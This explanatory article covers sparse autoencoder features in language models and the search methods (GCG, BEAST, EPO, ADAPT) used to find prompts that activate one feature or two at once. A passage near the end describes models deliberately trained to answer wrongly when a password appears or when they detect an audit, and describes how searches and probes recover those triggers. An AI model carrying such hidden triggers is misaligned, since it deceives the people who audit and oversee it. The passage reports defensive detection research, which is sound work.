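# Activating two sparse autoencoder features at once, and what it shows when this fails

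## Sparse autoencoders and the question of two features at once

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of unlabeled numbers, as a sum of a few active units from a set of thousands or millions. Each unit is called a feature, and many features fire (rise above zero) on something a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They found one feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another that fires on discussions of brain science.

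Researchers usually learn what a sparse autoencoder feature stands for by reading the text that activates it. They can also run an optimisation procedure that writes a prompt to activate a chosen feature as strongly as possible. A few researchers have searched for a single prompt that strongly activates two chosen features on the same word. They found such prompts for some pairs. For the pairs where they failed, they suggested that the two features were too distinct or that their patterns excluded each other. The direct evidence is thin, covering a handful of pairs in two small language models (OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B), so interpreting a failure depends heavily on how sparse autoencoders work in general.

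### From a token to a list of features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, holds one vector for each token, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, a picture that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made standard. Attention, which carries information between positions, also writes into the residual stream, so the vector at a token reflects the preceding words as well as the token itself. A feature can therefore fire on a token because of words several positions earlier. For example, Google DeepMind (2024) described an idiom feature that fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus".

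In GPT-2 Small that vector has 768 entries, and the model presumably keeps track of far more than 768 properties of text. The leading explanation is superposition: the model stores more properties than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space, and the directions are not all at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one direction also picks up any overlapping direction that is active on the same input. Superposition works because most properties are absent from most tokens, so overlapping directions are rarely active together. For example, a token about a bridge is seldom also about Korean grammar and tax law.

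The same rarity makes it possible to undo the packing. Recovering a long list of property values from a short vector would normally be hopeless, since many different lists would fit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, point out that the problem becomes solvable only because the list is mostly zeros. An SAE is a cheap approximate solver for it, and it has two steps. Writing x for the model's activation vector at one token:

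a = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector a holds the feature activations, one number per feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. Its dot product with x measures how far x points in that direction, the bias b_enc raises or lowers the result, and the function f sets negative or too-small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, the vector that a feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

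In a toy example with two dimensions, three features A, B and C have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), used for both encoding and decoding. Every entry of b_enc is −0.5, b_dec is zero, and f is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Activation vector x | W_enc x + b_enc (A, B, C) | Feature activations (A, B, C) | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3.5, 2.5, −5.5) | (3.5, 2.5, 0) | (3.5, 2.5) |
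| (−4, −3) | (−4.5, −3.5, 4.5) | (0, 0, 4.5) | (−3.6, −2.7) |
| (0.4, 0.3) | (−0.1, −0.2, −1.0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Features A and B both fire on the vector (4, 3), and their sum nearly reconstructs it. Feature C fires alone on the opposite vector. The small vector (0.4, 0.3) activates no features because the bias cuts off weak matches. The bias also makes the two successful reconstructions slightly too short.

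Real SAEs learn all these numbers. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total feature activation, so a feature should fire only when it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. Other designs change the function f. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, mostly uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. The TopK design keeps the K largest activations on each token and discards the rest. McDougall and colleagues also start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, but the two can diverge during training, so the direction that activates a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

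Papers use "feature" both for a learned unit of an SAE, which many call a latent, and for a property that the language model itself represents. Here, "feature" alone means the learned unit, and "true feature" means the model's own property. Researchers know the true features for certain only in toy models, where they chose those features themselves. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a real model consists of features in any deep sense or whether features are a convenient description of it. Even the description calls for caution, because Korznikov and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment Shi and colleagues review, found that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature with a clear label may not match a true feature, so a failed attempt to activate two features at once is primarily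 evidence about the learned units.

### Both active, both high, both somewhere in the prompt

Despite the name, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually have many features active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and somewhat fewer than 300 were active on an average token. McDougall and colleagues set targets of between 10 and 150 active features per token. In GPT-2 Small, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) found that the average levelled off at around 30 as SAEs got larger, counting a feature as active only above a value of 1.5 to exclude noise.

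Thirty active features form 435 pairs on every token, so co-activation is ordinary. But each token activates only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. A 24,576-feature dictionary (the full set of features of one SAE), one of the sizes Clarke and colleagues used, contains about 302 million.

Two features can both be above zero on a token when one or both are only weakly active. Weak activations are a poor guide to what a feature represents. Templeton and colleagues found that features in general become less specific as their activation falls, and that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A stricter test is whether both features are high on the same token, each near the top of its own range. Joint maximisation aims for this by searching for one input that drives two chosen features as high as possible on one token.

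A looser question is whether both features are high somewhere in the same prompt, even on different tokens. This is usually easy to arrange, since a writer can put two subjects side by side. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, with one feature for the legalisation of drugs and another for Wonder Woman. Its hand-written prompt about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis ends in the invented word "Wonder-weed". The Wonder Woman feature fires on "Wonder-" and the legalisation feature on "weed", so both are active in the prompt but never on the same token.

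### What counts as high

Features activate on different scales, so their raw activations can't be compared directly. One feature may peak at 15 and another at 150, and Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), who present *ADAPT*, a method for writing prompts that activate features, observe that peaks tend to be much larger in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers therefore run the model over a large body of text and record each feature's peak, called its highest corpus activation. The activation ratio is the activation an optimised prompt reaches divided by this peak. If the corpus peak is 40 and the prompt reaches 30, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio above 1 means the optimised prompt activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus did.

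Two features give two ratios, and the lower one matters more, because a prompt can reach 1.2 on one feature and 0.1 on the other. How high the ratios must be is a matter of judgement, and Cardoso and colleagues call their cut-off for a successful single-feature search arbitrary. The ratio also depends on the corpus used to find each feature's peak. Shabalin and colleagues took their peaks in GPT-2 Small from about 3 million tokens. A larger sample could only have raised those peaks, which would have lowered the ratios for the same prompts.

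A feature's density is the fraction of tokens in ordinary text on which it is above zero. Most features have low density, but a minority are dense. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty that eliminated every feature firing on more than 10 per cent of tokens. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in a thousand, they will fire together by chance on about one token in a million, or about three times in a corpus of 3 million tokens. Even a perfectly compatible pair may therefore have almost no examples to read, which is a good reason to use optimisation to write prompts that activate both features.

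Locality measures how concentrated a feature's activation is on single tokens rather than spread over a passage. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for prompt-writing methods, gives French detection as an example of a feature with low locality, since it can stay active over a whole paragraph. Cardoso and colleagues calculate locality from the texts that activate the feature most. They divide the highest activation in each text by the sum of the activations over all its tokens, then average the results. A feature with activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 scores 8/8, or 1, and one with activations 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 scores 4/20, or 0.2. Locality matters for pairs because a feature that is high across a whole paragraph can overlap with a second feature on many tokens, while two features with locality near 1 have to activate on exactly the same token.

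### Four ways for two features to be distinct

Shabalin and colleagues explain that their two features are distinct enough to make joint activation difficult, but "distinct" could mean several things. Two features can differ in meaning, so that a person reading their top examples would describe them differently. They can differ in direction, with a wide angle between their encoder directions, their decoder directions or both. They can fire on different tokens of ordinary text. Finally, there may be no single input that activates both strongly on the same token, which is what a joint search tries to test.

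If two SAE features never fire on the same token of a corpus, some other input might still activate both. Suppose an SAE's corpus is almost entirely English, and the SAE has one feature for French and another for bridges. The two differ in meaning, their directions might well be close to perpendicular, and they might never fire on the same token of the corpus. Yet the French sentence "Le pont est fermé" could plausibly activate both strongly on "pont".

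In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found one feature that fires on "some of" and another that fires on "all of". A person would give them different labels, but both fire on "many of". As the wording moves from there towards "almost all of", the activation of the "some of" feature falls and that of the "all of" feature rises. The two features readily fire on the same tokens, but the fact that both can fire on a token at middling strength does not imply that both can peak on it.

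Two features that point in opposite directions and fire on different tokens may still represent a single variable. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that high-density features tend to come in pairs whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite. They interpret each pair as the SAE using two features for a single line, one for each end. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a reason: for a single number that is seldom near zero, the best SAE with non-negative activations uses two features pointing in opposite directions.

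All four senses concern what makes a feature fire, not how the model changes when someone turns the feature up by hand, which is called steering. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but that a single concept was spread over many features and steering one feature generally affected many concepts. Two features with clear labels may therefore not act separately, and they may stand for the same concept.

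When a search finds no input that activates both features, there are four possible explanations. The features may represent separate properties that no single token of text has together. The autoencoder may have split one concept between them, so that one feature is inactive where the other is active. The geometry of the activation space may rule out the pair, because the model can't produce a vector that points far enough along both encoder directions at once. Or a prompt that strongly activates both features may exist, but the search was too weak to find it.

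## Searching for a prompt that activates one feature

Methods for activating two features at once extend methods for activating one, which researchers first developed for image models. An image is a grid of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen unit's activation would rise as each pixel became brighter. Gradient ascent starts from random noise, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to make pictures of what individual units respond to. Researchers call this technique feature visualisation, or dreaming.

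Gradient ascent with no other constraint usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they traced part of the problem to the operations that shrink an image as it passes through the network, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Their remedies are forms of regularisation, which steers the search towards natural-looking inputs. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses the noise, though it also discourages real edges. Shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes. A learned model of real images gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the image model.

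The technique also works on SAE features. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise over many steps. Without a good starting image, the search collapsed into noise. The researchers therefore started from a picture the model generated with the feature turned up, then ran 100 steps of gradient ascent, which took about a minute per feature. For one feature, this produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right and an activation of 10.6, against a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. The training images that activated this feature shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, so the pattern was hard to see from those images alone. The researchers judged a set of examples by eye, so their evidence shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

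High activation did not guarantee a readable picture. Optimising a single raw channel of the same layer, with no SAE, raised its activation to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but the picture was a jumble of animal eyes, noses and fur.

### Why text is harder

Tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

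Although tokens are discrete, a language model first converts each one into a continuous vector, called its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. Gradient ascent can adjust these vectors freely, but the optimised vectors generally match no token in the table, and replacing each with the nearest real token changes the input. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites earlier work on the language model BERT in which this replacement could leave the activation low. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) rejects the approach for much the same reason. Both papers instead search over real tokens and use the gradient only to decide which ones to try.

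### Ranking tokens with a gradient

Looking up a row in a table has no gradient, but it gives the same result as a matrix multiplication that does. Write a token as a one-hot vector x, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the chosen token. If W_E is the embedding table, then the token's embedding is

e = x W_E

Let g be the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to e, and let w_v be the embedding of token v. The gradient with respect to x then has the entry w_v · g for token v. Replacing the current token u with v should therefore change the activation by about

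(w_v − w_u) · g

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position, or about half a million possible swaps for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2.

The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. In a toy example, the activation is 2a + b − a², where (a, b) is one token's embedding. If the current token's embedding is (0, 0), the activation is 0 and the gradient is (2, 1).

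| Replacement token | Embedding | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| road | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −2 | −3 |

The gradient correctly ranks "cat" last, but it ranks "road" above "bridge", even though "road" is useless. A sensible search uses the gradient to choose a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which came out of research on adversarial prompts, does exactly this. Cardoso and colleagues ran it on SAE features with the following settings:

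1. Take a ten-token prompt, run the model and the SAE on it, and read the target feature's activation on the last token. Run a backward pass to estimate the effect of every possible swap.
2. Choose one position at random. From the 512 tokens with the best estimates for that position, sample 32.
3. Put each of the 32 tokens into the prompt in turn and run the model on the result.
4. Keep the prompt with the highest activation and return to step 1.

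They repeated this 50 times on six prompts in parallel and reported the highest activation among the six. The number of steps varies widely between studies. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which uses GCG to reconstruct the prompt behind a generated image, describes runs of 3,000 steps.

An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, which makes the search harder. Below the feature's threshold, a small change to the input doesn't change the activation, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to rank swaps. A search can avoid this by maximising the encoder's output before the threshold is applied, which still rises as an inactive feature gets closer to firing.

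GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck when an improvement requires changing two tokens together. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Replacing either token alone makes the text less natural and may not raise the activation, even if replacing both would help. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends GCG with a population of prompts, each optimized for a different weighting of activation and fluency.

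The result of a search also depends on the prompt it starts from. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG to search for prompts that make a model respond as it does to an original prompt. For 90 of 100 prompts, searches that started from a guess written by GPT-4 came closer to the original's behaviour than searches that started from arbitrary tokens.

### Beam search and ADAPT

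BEAST, another method from adversarial research, builds prompts from left to right without using gradients. It uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. For each prompt in the beam, BEAST samples several likely next tokens from the model's predictions. It then scores all the extended prompts and keeps the best for the next step. In the version Cardoso and colleagues tested, the beam held 128 prompts and each had 32 continuations, giving 4,096 candidates per step for ten steps. The method is fast because it needs no backward passes, and a single run of the model on a prompt gives both the prompt's score and the predictions for the next token.

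Beam search can only add tokens to the end of the prompt. It measures the feature's activation on the last token, so the feature has to fire on each newly added token. Cardoso and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that fires only on the token "foo". Beam search can't go back and change earlier words, so it would tend to produce a prompt ending in "foo foo foo", even though better-chosen words before a single "foo" might have raised the activation further.

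Their own method, ADAPT, combines the two approaches. It starts with three separate beam searches from a pool of 5,000 single tokens. At each step, a search can add a token at the end or insert one in the middle, so it can improve the context as well as the ending. ADAPT keeps the best prompts from any step, which can be shorter than the full ten tokens.

It then refines the prompts for 25 rounds. In each round, it is equally likely to make a GCG swap, which uses the gradient, or to replace a token with one the model predicts at that position, which needs no gradient. The second method can also insert tokens into prompts that are still too short. A penalty on unlikely text increases during the run.

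ADAPT also keeps its prompts different from one another. If it kept only the ten best candidates, small variations on one good prompt would soon fill every place, and the search would be stuck if that prompt was a dead end. ADAPT therefore keeps the prompts from its three beam searches in separate groups and guarantees each group two places for its best prompts. The other four places are open to all groups and go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, though no group may take more than twice its proportional share of them. Before a round without gradients, which takes less compute, the number of open places rises from four to fourteen. Keeping the groups separate also lets one run return several quite different prompts for the same feature.

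### How well the searches work

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT, GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between layer 3 and layer 25. They drew the features from the first 1,000 in each layer's SAE and spread them over low, medium and high levels of density, locality and diversity. Diversity is the number of different tokens on which a feature peaks in its top examples, divided by the number of examples. The count ignores capitalization, so a feature that peaks on "the" or "The" in all 20 of its top examples has a diversity of 1/20.

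They scored each prompt by its activation ratio and by its activation rank, which is the place the prompt would take among the feature's 15 strongest examples from a corpus. A rank of 1 means the prompt activates the feature more strongly than all 15 examples, and a rank of 16 means it activates the feature less strongly than any of them. A prompt can have a good rank but a low ratio. Suppose a feature's strongest corpus example reaches 100 and the next 14 all lie between 40 and 50. A prompt that reaches 60 has a rank of 2 but a ratio of only 0.6, because the ratio compares it with one unusually strong example. Rank can't distinguish a prompt that falls just short of the 15th example from one that doesn't activate the feature at all, since both get a 16.

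For each pair of methods, the table below gives the percentage of features on which the first method reached a higher activation than the second.

| First method | Second method | First method higher (% of features) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0 |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6 |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4 |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2 |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4 |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2 |

ADAPT beat each of the other methods on most features, and its average activation ratio matched or exceeded theirs at every layer. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. GCG and BEAST each often succeeded on features where the other failed, which helps explain why a combination of the two does well.

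The comparison with EPO is not quite even, because EPO searches for versions of a prompt that trade activation for fluency, while GCG had six independent attempts at the highest activation. The percentages also count wins without measuring their size. Even so, plain GCG beat ADAPT, the strongest method in the comparison, on 144 of the 486 features, so a low score from any single method is weak evidence that a feature can't be activated more strongly.

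### Searching a corpus instead

The older way to find strong inputs is to scan a corpus, which also gives each feature's highest corpus activation. Other prompts can activate a feature more strongly than any text in the corpus. Graham and colleagues tested 205 features from two language models, counting only prompts about as predictable as text written by people. EPO beat the strongest corpus example on 95.1 per cent of the features it could be compared on. GPT-4o, which wrote prompts after seeing a description of each feature and its top examples, did so on 17.3 per cent. The researchers chose the features by hand and left out very rare and very common ones, so the figure for an average feature could be different.

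Optimisation had less of an advantage in a test by Thompson and colleagues. They took 350 random directions in the residual stream of Pythia-12B, an open language model, and looked for text that pushed the model's activation vector along each one. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens when it could produce any text, but slightly worse when they restricted it to reasonably predictable text.

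A corpus scan can easily miss rare triggers. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes examples and statistics for SAE features, bases its dashboard for one Gemma 2 2B SAE on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. A sample of that size would probably not contain a trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, and on average 15 per cent of the features in a layer never fired. When they switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent never fired. Most of the features that hadn't fired on the first corpus were therefore working normally, but that corpus didn't contain what they respond to.

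Optimisation can find some of these rare triggers. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple". Joining several of these phrases, as in "i.e. for example", activated it even more strongly. At a similar level of fluency, the optimised prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than its top examples from 500 million tokens of text.

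Trying tokens directly takes less compute. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes placing candidate tokens in a few short templates and measuring the feature's response to each. For one feature, the strongest token was "endforeach", a programming keyword that appeared in none of the corpus examples on Neuronpedia. The site shows only a selection of examples, so the keyword may still have been in the corpus.

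Optimisation is much worse at finding triggers when partial matches have no effect. Graham and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1 per cent of attempts and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither method recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". A search that changes one token at a time gets no guidance if the model's behaviour changes only once the whole phrase is present. The misspelling "exmaple" was easier to find, presumably because many similar strings already activate the neuron to some degree.

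These password searches targeted the model's output, which is a less direct target than an internal activation. In a related test, the trigger was a sign that someone was auditing the model, and searches on the output failed to find it. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to train a probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, and ran EPO on that direction. The resulting prompts brought out the hidden behaviour almost every time. An SAE feature is also an internal target, so activating a single feature is probably easier than the password results suggest.

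A corpus can't always separate what causes a feature's activation from what happens to accompany it. If every top example is a French recipe, the feature might represent French, cooking or both. An optimised prompt helps here because it only has to contain what raises the activation. However, optimisation tends to return one extreme example, while a corpus shows the whole range. Olah and colleagues had a unit whose optimised image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but when they changed the search to produce several different images, they found that the unit responded mostly to fur. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B has a similar problem, since below an activation of 5 it responds to many prompts unrelated to examples.

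### The cost of each search

A corpus scan covers every feature in the SAE at once, so its compute is fixed, while the compute for optimisation grows with the number of features. With the settings Thompson and colleagues used, one EPO run tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens each, or about 0.9 million tokens, and took around 200 seconds on one GPU. A scan the size of Neuronpedia's processes about as many tokens as five such runs, and the 500-million-token scan by Thompson and colleagues about as many as 540. Optimisation therefore takes less compute for a handful of features, especially if the alternative is scanning a very large corpus.

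For a whole SAE, scanning a corpus is more practical than searching for prompts. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per search, so one search for each of the 16,384 features in a Gemma 2 2B SAE would take one processor about 15 days. That is feasible, but searching for all of the SAE's roughly 134 million feature pairs at the same speed would take about 340 years. A corpus scan can count in a single pass how often every pair fires together, whereas someone has to choose which pairs to try before searching for prompts that activate them.

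## Whether the optimised prompt has to be fluent

A search that rewards only activation tends to return gibberish. GCG prompts mix languages, punctuation and word fragments, because any token can fill any position. Some researchers therefore add a fluency penalty, which lowers a prompt's score when it is hard for a language model to predict. Others have found that the penalty hinders the search without making the results any clearer. The disagreement matters especially for pairs of features, because a prompt that combines two unrelated subjects is usually harder to predict than a prompt about one.

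Thompson and colleagues wanted fluent prompts because a person has to read them. Sensible text makes up a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so a search with no preference for such text will almost never find it. But they didn't want perfectly ordinary text, because they thought much of the value of optimisation lies in prompts slightly outside what a corpus contains, such as the misspelling "exmaple".

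Graham and colleagues want to find the contexts in which a model misbehaves before its developer releases it. They argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use, are harder to detect, reveal more about the model's mechanisms and are more likely to generalise to similar inputs. These are starting assumptions. Their experiments measure how fluent the prompts are and how strongly they activate their targets, but don't test whether fluent prompts generalise better.

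### Measuring fluency

Both groups measure fluency by cross-entropy, the mean of −ln p over the prompt's tokens, where p is the probability a language model gives each token based on the ones before it. If the three tokens of a short prompt have probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001, their values of −ln p are 2.3, 3.9 and 6.9, and the cross-entropy is about 4.4. Lower values mean more predictable text. A model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would average 10.8.

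Short stretches of real text score fairly high because the model has little context to predict from. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large text collection, and found a mean score of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat scores below about 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure. A prompt that repeats one word is easy to predict, so it scores well even though a reader learns little from it. Graham and colleagues add that the measure favours generic sentences and that the score depends on the language model used to compute it.

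### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

EPO, the method that Thompson and colleagues built on GCG, gives a prompt t the score

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the activation of the chosen unit, C(t) is the mean cross-entropy of the prompt, and λ sets the price of unpredictable text. With λ at zero the score is plain activation. With a large λ the search gives up a lot of activation for a small gain in fluency.

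No single λ suits every unit. The researchers ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B and listed the strongest prompt at each level of fluency. For a neuron in layer 12, the best prompt with a cross-entropy below 4.6 kept 73 per cent of the highest activation in the run. For a neuron in layer 2, the same limit kept only 39 per cent. EPO therefore optimises for several values of λ at once:

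1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and set eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the whole score, including the fluency term, to shortlist 512 tokens at every position. Make 32 copies of the prompt, each with one randomly chosen swap from the shortlist.
3. Score all 256 copies under each λ, and keep the best copy for each. One copy may win several places.
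4. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, draw a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best under it, and rebuild the population from that prompt.

Forcing eight different winners performed substantially worse than allowing one copy to win several places. The restarts are there because both EPO and GCG often get stuck. A restart discards most of the population's progress, but within about ten rounds the new prompts were typically better than the old ones at every level of fluency.

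The result is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, made up of the prompts that no other prompt in the search beats on both activation and fluency. The user picks a point on the curve after the run instead of guessing λ beforehand. A different model can score fluency if it splits text into the same tokens, and the researchers found that scoring with larger models gave prompts that were easier to understand.

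### The "example" neuron

The table illustrates the curve with four prompts that EPO found for the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "for example", and gives their scores under two values of λ.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 | 6.33 | 2.90 |
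| Select Correspond with Source ( For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 | 7.38 | 1.21 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The "Longlowball" prompt scores best when λ is below about 0.66, and the "frequency" prompt scores best above that. The "priced" prompt is off the curve because the "frequency" prompt is both more fluent and more activating. The "exampl" prompt is on the curve for these four, since none of the others is both more fluent and more activating, but no value of λ would select it. A weighted sum can miss prompts where the curve bends inwards, so even trying every value of λ may not find the whole curve.

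A reader could work out what the neuron responds to from any of the four prompts, because "For example" is legible even at the end of a string that begins with "Longlowball". The fluent prompt has one advantage. Every word in it fits, so a reader doesn't have to wonder whether something like "Longlowball" contributes to the activation.

The larger problem was that results varied between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on this neuron from different random prompts, and the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. At an activation of 2.4, the neuron is not yet specific to examples, so an unlucky run could miss the pattern.

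### Adapting EPO to SAE features

Thompson and colleagues did not study SAE features. Shabalin and colleagues, who ran the search for Wonder Woman and drug legalisation, tried the original EPO code on SAE features in GPT-2 Small, then wrote their own version and ran it on Gemma 1 2B. Their version kept eight prompts, each with 20 free tokens, at λ values between 1 and 20. It tested 128 candidates for each prompt in each of 750 rounds, for a total of 768,000, ten times as many as in the original settings.

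They mainly changed how the search proposes tokens. It samples replacements from the model's own predictions given the preceding words, so most candidates are plausible before the penalty applies. In a fifth of cases it uses only these predictions, without the gradient's shortlist. It sometimes changes several tokens at once, and one time in ten it also swaps two tokens.

They also changed the target, maximising the dot product between the residual stream and the feature's decoder direction, without the SAE's bias or scaling. This number still varies when the feature is inactive, which avoids the zero gradients. But it isn't the feature's activation, and the researchers warned that their values can't be compared with Neuronpedia's. For a feature that fires on repeated tokens, one of the strongest prompts included the fragment "shenan", which repeats nothing. The researchers suspected that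 the search had picked a token the feature makes the model more likely to write, rather than one that makes the feature fire.

As a side effect, the fluency penalty filled the first position of the prompt with a few odd fragments, including "increa" and "maneu", because Gemma gave them a high probability at the start of a text. The researchers fixed this by placing the usual opening of a chat message before the prompt.

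The results for single features give reasons both for and against requiring fluency. Several of the strongest prompts for a feature that fires on "quite" were little more than the word repeated many times, and the researchers displayed more fluent ones instead. Another feature, for warnings about explicit material, seemed to depend on only the few tokens just before the one where it fired. A heavier fluency penalty would have made the rest of the prompt read better, but the researchers thought the extra text wouldn't help interpret the feature. For pairs, they could not find a prompt that activated both features at any reasonable fluency weight, so they cut the weight to almost nothing.

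### A benchmark for fluent prompts

The SAE task of Graham and colleagues uses 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and accepts a prompt only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. They chose these limits to match the range they observed in human-written text. The lower limit excludes prompts that mostly repeat a word, and the upper limit excludes gibberish.

Five annotators rated 80 texts from 0 to 5 to check that cross-entropy tracks what people mean by fluency. Their mean ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the negative cross-entropies. The texts came from a different task in the benchmark, in which a method rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word the model predicts at the end. Story sentences are much more like ordinary prose than prompts optimised for an SAE feature are, so the agreement could be weaker on SAE prompts.

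The benchmark's fluency window is also generous. The "Longlowball" prompt, at 7.68, would pass, although it is well above the limit of about 6 that Thompson and colleagues set for ordinary text. The two numbers come from different models and prompt lengths, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a prompt can clearly count as fluent in this benchmark without reading like normal writing.

The researchers proposed two variants of EPO, both meant to keep the search from getting stuck when it changes one token at a time. EPO-Assist sends the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for new ones that follow the same patterns in natural language. The search then continues from both the old and new prompts. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing tokens from the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, it freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the feature is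 most active, plus a random quarter of the others, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest. This replaces about 20 tokens of their 36-token prompts in one step.

Each cell in the table is the percentage of features on which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's method, counting only prompts inside the window. Opposite cells don't always add up to 100.

| | EPO | EPO-Assist | EPO-Inpainting | GCG |
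|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 38.0 | 37.0 | 92.4 |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0 | – | 42.0 | 93.7 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0 | 56.0 | – | 92.4 |
| GCG | 6.3 | 5.1 | 7.6 | – |

Both variants did slightly better than plain EPO. Graham and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 50.5 to 69.6 for EPO-Inpainting against EPO, and of 47.4 to 66.3 for EPO-Assist, which includes an even split. These intervals come from a breakdown of the 102 Gemma features. The percentages in that breakdown are almost identical to the headline ones, so the headline figures probably describe only the Gemma half of the set.

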